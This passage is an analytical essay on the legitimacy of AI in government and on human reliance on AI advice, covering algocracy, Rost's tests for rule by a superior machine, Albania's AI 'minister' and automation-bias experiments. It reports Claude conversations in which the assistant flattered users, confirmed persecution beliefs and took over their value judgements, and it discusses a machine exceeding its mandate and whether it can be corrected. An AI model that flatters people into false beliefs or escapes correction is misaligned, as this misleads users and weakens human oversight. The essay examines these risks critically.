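Estlund still cares how good decisions are. Tossing a coin would treat citizens equally, since none of them could change the result, but nobody would accept it as a way of making laws. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has to hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury got it wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at getting it right. Democracy similarly has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that passes the acceptability test, but it doesn't have to do better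 than a machine. If fewer people would have drowned under the machine, Estlund is asking citizens to put up with more deaths for the sake of a government that they can all accept.

### The case for giving power to the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan favours *epistocracy*, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* that Brennan thinks he can avoid Estlund's fallacy. Brennan claims that ignorance or irrationality can be enough to disqualify someone from having power over others, not that expertise is enough to justify it. If a jury convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, the defendant can reasonably demand a different jury. Brennan thinks people have a similar complaint against incompetent voters, because they can't opt out of the decisions those voters make.

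This argument could take power away from ignorant voters without giving any to a machine. A defendant has a right to a competent jury, not the best possible one, and a human government could be competent too. But the standard of competence may rise as better tools appear. A doctor who refuses to look at a scan today is negligent, though in 1850 there were no scans to look at. A minister who ignored an excellent forecasting system might be incompetent by Brennan's standard. She would then have a duty to consult the system, which is much weaker than a duty to obey it.

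Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that citizens of a diverse society have reason to follow different experts, or none, so no expert has authority over all of them. A single AI system that advised everybody well would weaken this argument, but only if people with very different values could all tell that it was serving them.

Central banks and courts are a stronger argument for the machine. Nobody elects the people who set interest rates, and their decisions can make a family lose its house. Parliaments gave them this power because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term and let inflation rise. This arrangement avoids the expert/boss fallacy because the bankers' authority comes from a law that parliament passed and can repeal, and their expertise is only a reason for passing it. A parliament could pass a similar law giving the flood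 system control of the dykes for five years, and Estlund's theory doesn't obviously rule that out. So a wiser machine would have no right to decide just because it was wiser, but a community might have good reasons to give it that right. Whether that would be acceptable depends on whether people could still oversee the machine as they oversee a central bank.

### The threat of algocracy

*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the legal scholar John Danaher, argues that government by algorithm could undermine legitimacy even if no law gives machines the right to decide. Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them, though officials may still make the final decision. He argues that legitimate procedures must be open to participation and understandable to people, and that growing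 reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but the workers can't find anything without the machine. He thinks it would be wrong to treat citizens this way. If a tax authority uses an algorithm to choose whom to investigate, people should be able to examine the factors it uses, not just know that its purpose is to find tax evaders. Examining those factors is difficult because companies and agencies keep the methods secret, because systems that learn from data often can't produce explanations of their outputs, and because programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones until no one understands the whole.

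One possible response is *resistance*, which means blocking or dismantling these systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical or even desirable. Understaffed tax agencies can catch more evaders with algorithms, which helps pay for public services, and a well-designed system might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces. He prefers *accommodation*, which keeps the systems while trying to preserve people's part in the decisions, but he finds problems with all four versions he considers:

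- Human reviewers could check the algorithms, as European data protection law already required for some decisions. But ordinary citizens and judges would need experts to explain the algorithms to them, so this might only replace algocracy with epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking. Modest improvements would bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans, who can't follow these systems either.
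- Citizens could record officials with their own cameras and sensors. The recordings wouldn't explain how an algorithm reached its decision.
- Everyone could have a personal AI assistant to interpret the other systems. Danaher notes that in the best human-computer chess teams of the time, the humans deferred more to the computer than top players tended to, so such partnerships might speed up the loss of control.

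He ends with only a little hope for combining the first two. Personal assistants look far more practical now than in 2016, since anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a tax decision. But a citizen who can't check the chatbot's explanation is still deferring to an adviser.

Chomanski (2022) replies that Danaher's critics of algorithms compare real machines with ideal humans. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases but is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. Advice from a sage who never explains herself makes the queen more accurate, which seems like an improvement. He then imagines that the queen instead develops an intuition she can't put into words, and becomes more accurate still. If people would welcome that, Chomanski says, they should also welcome the queen deferring to the sage whenever the two disagree, provided it makes her equally accurate. He also cites studies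 of real judges, including one in which judges setting bail said they had weighed a complex set of factors, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutors' recommendations.

This is a good reason not to demand more of machines than of judges. But a judge's stated reasons are useful even when they aren't why she ruled as she did, because a higher court can overturn her if they are bad. Chomanski's example also relies on trustworthy auditors who know how often the sage is right. And because the queen rules throughout, he has shown at most that someone who already has authority may defer to a wiser adviser, not that the adviser has a right to rule.

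Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so he thinks critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument. They could base it on the duties of the people who install the algorithm. A cabinet owes citizens an explanation of how it uses its power, and it still owes them one after handing that power to an algorithm.

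Another objection to algocracy applies even if everyone understands the algorithms. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with and resist one another. A clerk can refuse an unlawful order or warn a journalist. If software does the clerk's job, a government that wants to abuse its power needs fewer people to cooperate.

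### Rost's test for rule by a superior mind

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) asks what would happen if the gap in ability were much larger than the one between a central banker and a member of parliament. He argues that theories of government assume *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity between the minds of rulers and the people they govern. Nobody had to state this assumption while all rulers were human.

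Rost imagines a system far more capable than any human institution, with a limited constitutional role such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so his objections don't depend on a hostile machine. He then applies six tests, and the system would have to pass all of them.

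| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It is open about its reasoning, justifies its decisions and faces consequences | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might remove, though this is disputed |
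| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't do well | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Institutional resilience | Government keeps working if it fails | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

The four structural failures would affect any version of the arrangement, though Rost thinks institutions might repair two of them. One of these is the steady growth of the machine's role. Legislatures might give it more to do because it had done well, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. Its role could also grow without a crisis, because the boundaries between subjects are vague. Rost suggests firm constitutional limits, crisis rules written in advance and an independent body to settle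 disputes about boundaries, but these might not be enough. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a formal procedure to object that a proposed European Union law on collective action exceeded the Union's role. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked political support.

The other repairable failure is dependence on a single system. Several systems could check one another, although they might share mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data.

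The first problem that Rost thinks better institutions can't solve concerns *public reason*, John Rawls's requirement that governments justify their power with reasons that citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes opacity, which researchers might fix by building tools that show how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where the reasoning is beyond any human mind even if people can see all of it. Incomprehensible reasoning differs from a 200-page court judgment, which is hard to read but which a diligent reader can follow.

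The second is *non-domination*, which comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit considers people unfree if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The usual remedy for domination is to replace officials or limit their powers. Rost says this remedy doesn't work when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, because people gain little from a legal right to override the machine if they can't tell when to use it.

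He also argues that public reason, accountability and non-domination would all weaken together if nobody could evaluate what the ruler is doing, because each of them requires somebody who can. By contrast, a central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to parliament, which can replace its governor.

Rost considers the objection that his result is circular, since a machine that nobody can understand is bound to fail tests that require understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so he hasn't rigged them. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can understand all of those institutions, at least in principle. His classification is still useful because it separates problems that lawyers and engineers could work on from those they couldn't.

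A more serious weakness is the inference that a system with superior ability must reason in ways people cannot understand. Someone who could never plan routes for two hundred school buses can still check that a proposed plan collects every child. Rost accepts that his verdict on public reason would change if opacity turned out to be the only problem, and he suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. Those areas would include flood forecasting.

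### When the machine advises and a person signs

Rost mainly considers a machine with binding power, but his tests also matter for machines that only advise. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, although the developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings to judges about the program's limitations and held that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this distinction can hold while the gap in ability between judge and machine is modest, because judges can still exercise independent judgement.

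Suppose the gap is large, but the elected flood minister still signs. The voters and the law gave her the authority to decide, which answers Estlund's question about what makes her boss. She can lose her job over a bad decision, so she is still partly accountable. But she can't explain the decision to the farmers, so the problem of public reason remains.

Whether the farmers are dominated, in Pettit's sense, depends on how much control the minister has in practice. If she would sign anything the system recommended, whoever can alter the system has power over the farmers, who can't vote that person out. Limits on the system's role may be weaker than if it held office, because Parliament would have to pass a law to extend an office-holder's powers, while a minister can start asking the system about schools or policing without telling anyone. If every ministry uses the same system, they may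 all make the same mistake.

An election therefore settles who has the right to decide, but Rost's other problems return as the elected person loses effective control. *Don't Tread on Me*, a Stimson Center paper on AI and American democracy, calls for decisions made with AI to remain under identifiable human authority and to be transparent enough for people to contest. An official's signature on such a decision identifies who is responsible but doesn't make the decision transparent.

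### A prime minister's chatbots and a virtual minister

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI services, including ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence, and said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman said the prime minister didn't enter sensitive information.

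Dignum was right that nobody had elected the chatbot, but Kristersson hadn't given it any of his formal authority. He remained answerable to parliament, which could dismiss him, and to voters, with a general election due in September 2026. Asking for the opposite view may even have widened his options. But the public didn't see the conversations, so it couldn't tell how much the answers influenced him or how much effective control he kept over his decisions.

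Albania did the reverse and gave the title of minister to a piece of software. The government launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on its public services website, depicted as a woman in traditional dress. A state agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his cabinet. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reported that it would decide all public tenders, making them "100-percent corruption-free". Rama based his argument more on honesty than on wisdom. He promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

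The law firm Akin points out in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and that observers regard the appointment as symbolic. The government had the avatar, Diella, answer the constitutional objection in a speech to parliament. Its script said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. But the president's decree appointing Rama had also made him responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human was accountable for it from the start.

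Diella's promised power over tenders has since shrunk. When Rama presented a new procurement system in 2026, he said that technology would support every stage but humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The government was only then ready to start building the system. Diella is to gather companies' records from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. Under these plans, Diella would work as an adviser despite having an office-holder's title. By November, Rama had announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, 24 Orë reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

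The actor Anila Bisha sued the government, saying that she had never agreed to the use of her face and voice for Diella, as Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. By Diella's first anniversary, investigators were also looking into alleged bid-rigging by the agency that developed it, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations don't show that anyone manipulated Diella, but they expose a gap in Rama's argument, because developers can take bribes even if their software can't. If Diella helps write the specifications and rank the bids, its developers could influence who wins a contract that an official signs. A losing bidder would then want to know whether the official had made an independent judgement.

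## Do people still judge for themselves when an AI advises them?

Psychologists test whether people judge AI advice for themselves by deliberately putting errors in it and seeing who catches them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

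Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) open next to the questions. Those with ChatGPT were free to ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation.

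People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and faulty advice 79.8 per cent. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. These scores include the questions they answered without consulting it.

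People followed bad advice four times out of five, but much of it probably didn't change whether they got the answer right. For every hundred questions on which the chatbot was faulty, people followed it on about 42 but got only about 14 fewer right than people working alone. If the chatbot made no difference to their other answers, they would probably have been wrong anyway in about two-thirds of the cases where they followed it, because it was recommending the mistake that people tend to make unaided. It is also hard to know how many of them surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense of adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny, because someone who mistakenly worked out for herself that the ball costs ten cents, and then saw the chatbot give the same answer, would count as having surrendered.

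There is also a decent argument in the results for using the chatbot. It was wrong about half the time, but people who had it averaged about 51 per cent, against 46 per cent for people without it. Used the same way, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that does better than people may be the best policy. But nobody had shown these participants the chatbot's record, whereas the flood minister in the earlier example had thirty forecasts to go on. The participants relied on whatever trust they already had in AI. Those who trusted it more followed more of the faulty advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less.

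### Deadlines, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone in these two experiments had access to the chatbot on all but one question, which served as the comparison.

| Condition | Correct without chatbot | Correct with accurate chatbot | Correct with faulty chatbot | Followed faulty advice when consulted |
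|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* | 72.3% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

*Only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

Under the deadline, people consulted the chatbot slightly less often and followed its faulty advice about as much as before, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. The deadline mainly made people's own thinking worse. In the pooled data from all three experiments, people in a hurry who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one themselves. An accurate chatbot made up for the whole loss. Under the deadline, people who used one did more than twice as well as people without one. This is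 a serious point in favour of machine advice in emergencies.

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people overrode faulty advice, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, and people also followed good advice slightly more often. So people can better tell good advice from faulty advice when they have a reason to try. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same people got both. People given faulty advice also still did much worse than they did alone. But the feedback was limited, since someone who used the chatbot on half of the questions would have seen it fail only once or twice. A ministry that scored its adviser on hundreds of forecasts might do better.

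### People who don't know how well they did

In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The confidence of people with the chatbot didn't reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied this overconfidence more closely. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test and required them to ask ChatGPT, whose answers were not altered, about each one at least once. A large sample who had earlier done the same problems without AI got 9.5 right on average. The participants using ChatGPT got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They were only slightly more confident in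 their right answers (82 out of 100) than in their wrong ones (77). A second study, with 452 people and a comparison group without AI, found the same pattern. Its participants could earn extra money by judging their own performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

The participants also guessed how many problems ChatGPT would solve by itself. Their average guess was 17.7, but it solved about 13.7. They overestimated ChatGPT's performance alone by about as much as they overestimated their joint performance with it. So they may have overestimated their joint performance because they thought too highly of ChatGPT, not because they mistook its work for their own.

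In the first study, people who knew more about the technology overestimated their scores by more. Konigsberg takes this as a sign that knowing how AI works doesn't stop people from wrongly believing they did the thinking themselves. But the correlation was only about 0.2, and Fernandes and colleagues warn against reading much into correlations that small. The result is better evidence that technical knowledge doesn't reduce overestimation than that it increases it.

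People also seem to misjudge how often they will turn to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would prefer to use it on 33 per cent of simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but the actual rate was 47 per cent. On the easiest versions, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. This matters little for such simple tasks, but a minister who plans to consult AI only on hard questions may end up consulting it on most questions.

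### Do experts do better?

The people in these experiments were solving puzzles outside their own fields, but physicians also made worse diagnoses when AI advice contained errors. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients with optional help from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent.

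About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the damage in those cases was probably about twice as large as the averages suggest. Because every doctor in the trial had access to the AI, the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better with none.

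Experience helps more than a short course, at least in reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so even they were wrong more often than right. These errors did not come from a deployed system, and a system that was wrong on 12 images out of 40 might not keep a radiologist's trust for long.

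*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work than those without it. On another task, chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results don't show which tasks AI gets wrong today. But the consultants had no reliable way of telling which kind of task they were facing, and better models don't obviously solve that problem, because people get less practice at spotting errors if errors become rarer.

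Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors who received a chatbot's assessments were copying them. A classifier trained to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot did little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ measurably either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a mistake. The researchers didn't plant any mistakes, and a chatbot that mostly agrees with doctors would barely change their notes even if they trusted it completely.

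### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion* and have often observed it after people see an algorithm make an error. Medical Economics reports that the effect appears in roughly 75 per cent of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Other experiments have found *algorithm appreciation*, where people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

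In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors kept control of their diagnoses but made worse ones than the AI did alone. The trial gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it would have done much better by simply submitting its answers.

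Some of the doctors may not have known how to get a good answer out of the model, so aversion may not be the whole explanation. In the Pakistani trial, trained doctors received ready-to-use recommendations. This difference may partly explain why the first group got so little from good advice while bad advice so easily misled the Pakistani doctors.

Ignoring a machine can also be reasonable. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. With no time limit, they got 51.5 per cent right, about the same as regular users, whom the chatbot sometimes helped and sometimes harmed. If the chatbot had nearly always been right, those who ignored it would have missed out on many correct answers. Participants had no way of knowing how accurate it was, so neither group deserves much credit for its choice.

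### Influence before the choice

Advice can also influence people through what it leaves out, as with the rail evacuation that the flood minister never saw. An alert doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis, but an omission gives the doctor nothing to reject. Override rates only count rejections of advice that was given, so they can't measure whether people resist this kind of influence. Shaw and Nave's participants could read the original question for themselves, which ministers often can't do.

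The wording of advice matters too. A minister may find a 70 per cent chance that the city's defences will fail a stronger reason to open the dyke than a 30 per cent chance that they will hold, although the two forecasts are the same. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most research on doctors has examined whether the model's diagnosis is correct, and neglected how its explanation affects them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing the reasons behind a recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong answers more.

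In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues about the reliability of AI advice help doctors judge it. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, produced by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

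The researchers present this as a way to preserve clinical judgement, and it may be one. The doctors' reasoning did improve, but some of them may only have started deferring to the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. Testing this would require showing doctors a green light next to a planted error and checking whether they still caught it. Whoever sets the colours has some power over the diagnoses, even if doctors sign off on each one.

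Flattery works differently because it starts from what the person already believes. An adviser that tells a minister her plan is excellent leaves her judgement in place but removes a reason to reconsider. Shaw and Nave's experiments couldn't detect this effect because their chatbot gave everyone the same wrong answer. It is easier to see when people talk to chatbots about their own lives.

### What people hand over to Claude

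Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations to avoid reading people's private messages. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

In one framework, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. Or, short of time, she might ask it to write her public comment, which then misstates her position. The last case is close to the loss of effective control,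 since what she submits no longer depends on what she wants.

Transcripts rarely reveal what people really value, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations in which such a thing could happen. They call this disempowerment *potential* and divide it into three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential is present when the AI could give someone false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirmed stories of surveillance and persecution, or told people that they really were prophets.
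- Value judgement distortion potential is present when someone leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion potential is present when someone leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the AI. The most common form was asking for complete scripts, such as a break-up message to send word for word.

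Under this framework, deferring to the AI isn't disempowerment in itself, and neither is losing a skill, unless the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A minister who sensibly trusts a good forecast, for example, would not count as disempowered.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. The other two were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up around 40 per cent of all use.

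These rates are approximate. When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level on a four-level scale. But "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so this doesn't show much about how accurate the severe rates are. The data also come from a single company's product, and people who use other assistants may behave differently.

In most of these conversations, users asked for what Claude gave them. When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by flattering users and agreeing with what they already believed, and it rarely invented facts. Users who wanted moral verdicts almost always asked for them outright. A few users later regretted what they had done. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, and some of these people had sent a message that Claude drafted and then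 told it "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it were more common, at 0.048 per cent, and most of those people expressed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation separately, and people who regret taking advice may never go back to say so.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about relationships and other personal subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out at around the same time, but the researchers don't attribute the whole increase to them because it was gradual. People may have become more willing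 to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. If better models led fewer people to complain about simple failures, personal conversations would make up more of the sample even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for all three kinds. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values. But people who had taken on false beliefs and acted on them gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. These figures suggest that a company can't rely on its customers to complain. They don't prove that people like being disempowered, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

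This could affect how companies build assistants, because they often train them to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers took a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and used it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, ones that would take over people's decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't much change how common disempowering answers were, though the raw ratings might have suggested an increase.

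The study can detect only what is visible in a conversation. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband has plainly handed it a question about her values. But if a ministry official asks for a flood plan and gets one that values uninsured farmhouses at almost nothing, the conversation would probably look like a request for drafting help, because he never asked for a moral judgement and wouldn't know that the AI had made one.

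## When does human review improve a decision, and when does it make it worse?

A person who reviews an AI's recommendations can catch many of its mistakes and still make the decisions worse overall, because she may also reject correct ones. Whether her review helps depends on how often she does each and how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. When its recommendation is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *d*. When it is right, she spoils it with probability *f*, by overriding it with something wrong. The final decision is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it. The probability of a right decision is therefore:

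*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Suppose an AI alone would be right with probability *a*, and a human reviewer corrects a fraction *d* of its wrong answers but changes a fraction *f* of its right answers to wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*d*, the share of all decisions the reviewer corrects, is greater than *af*, the share she makes wrong.

A fairly good reviewer might correct half of the AI's mistakes (*d* = 0.5) and overturn one in twenty of its correct recommendations (*f* = 0.05). The table shows how she would change the results of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions from each of three AI systems.

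| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right recommendations she spoils | Accuracy after review | Share of her overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 86% | 71% |
| 90% | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 90.5% | 53% |
| 97% | 150 of 300 | 485 of 9,700 | 93.65% | 24% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but she raises the accuracy of the weakest system from 0.80 to 0.86 and lowers that of the strongest from 0.97 to 0.9365. The strongest system makes so few mistakes that she spoils more right recommendations than she corrects wrong ones. To improve on that system, she would have to bring *f* below about 0.0155, spoiling no more than about one right recommendation in 65.

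Institutions that don't know their reviewers' *d* and *f* can use a test based on the last column. On yes-or-no questions, review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. A ministry could check this if it recorded its overrides and later learned the correct answers.

A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so accuracy stays at *a*. To improve on the 80 per cent system, she has to be over four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, and over 32 times as likely to improve on the 97 per cent system. If she rejected one recommendation in ten at random, she would correct a tenth of the mistakes but spoil a tenth of the right answers, which would lower the 97 per cent system's accuracy to 87.6 per cent.

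### When some mistakes cost more than others

With the best system, the reviewer overrides about 3.2 correct decisions for every wrong one she corrects. Her review still reduces total harm if an uncorrected AI error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a mistaken override.

Suppose the flood system says that a dyke will hold. If it is wrong and nobody corrects it, people may drown. If the minister wrongly overrides it, a few thousand people spend a needless night in school gyms. The first mistake is far more than 3.2 times as bad, so her review is worth having even though most of her overrides are wrong. But if the system says to evacuate, a wrong override is the mistake that may drown people, and her review becomes dangerous even though *d* and *f* are the same. A ministry could reasonably let one duty officer order an evacuation against the system's advice but require two to cancel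 an evacuation that the system recommends.

People may take such consequences into account without being asked. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written statements, such as accounts of car accidents, were true, with advice from a simulated AI lie detector. The researchers measured how well the judgements separated lies from true statements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with 89 per cent accuracy scored 0.90 alone, but the people using it scored 0.76. With a detector that was barely better than a coin toss, people scored 0.57 against its 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

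Participants departed furthest from the detector's judgment when it indicated with high confidence that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overrating their ability to spot lies and partly to the social cost of calling someone a liar. If a false accusation is worse than a missed lie, some of those overrides would be sensible outside the laboratory, even though they lowered the score.

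### What the formula leaves out

The formula works only for questions with an agreed right answer, such as forecasts, so it can't score a choice about whose land to flood. In the earlier example, a minister who gave extra weight to the villagers' losses would keep the dyke shut when the system recommended opening it. Anyone who scored decisions by total euros lost would record her override as a spoiled recommendation. Researchers who scored many ministers this way would find a high *f* and might conclude that ministers should stop overriding the system, even though the ministers were only making the plan fit their own aims.

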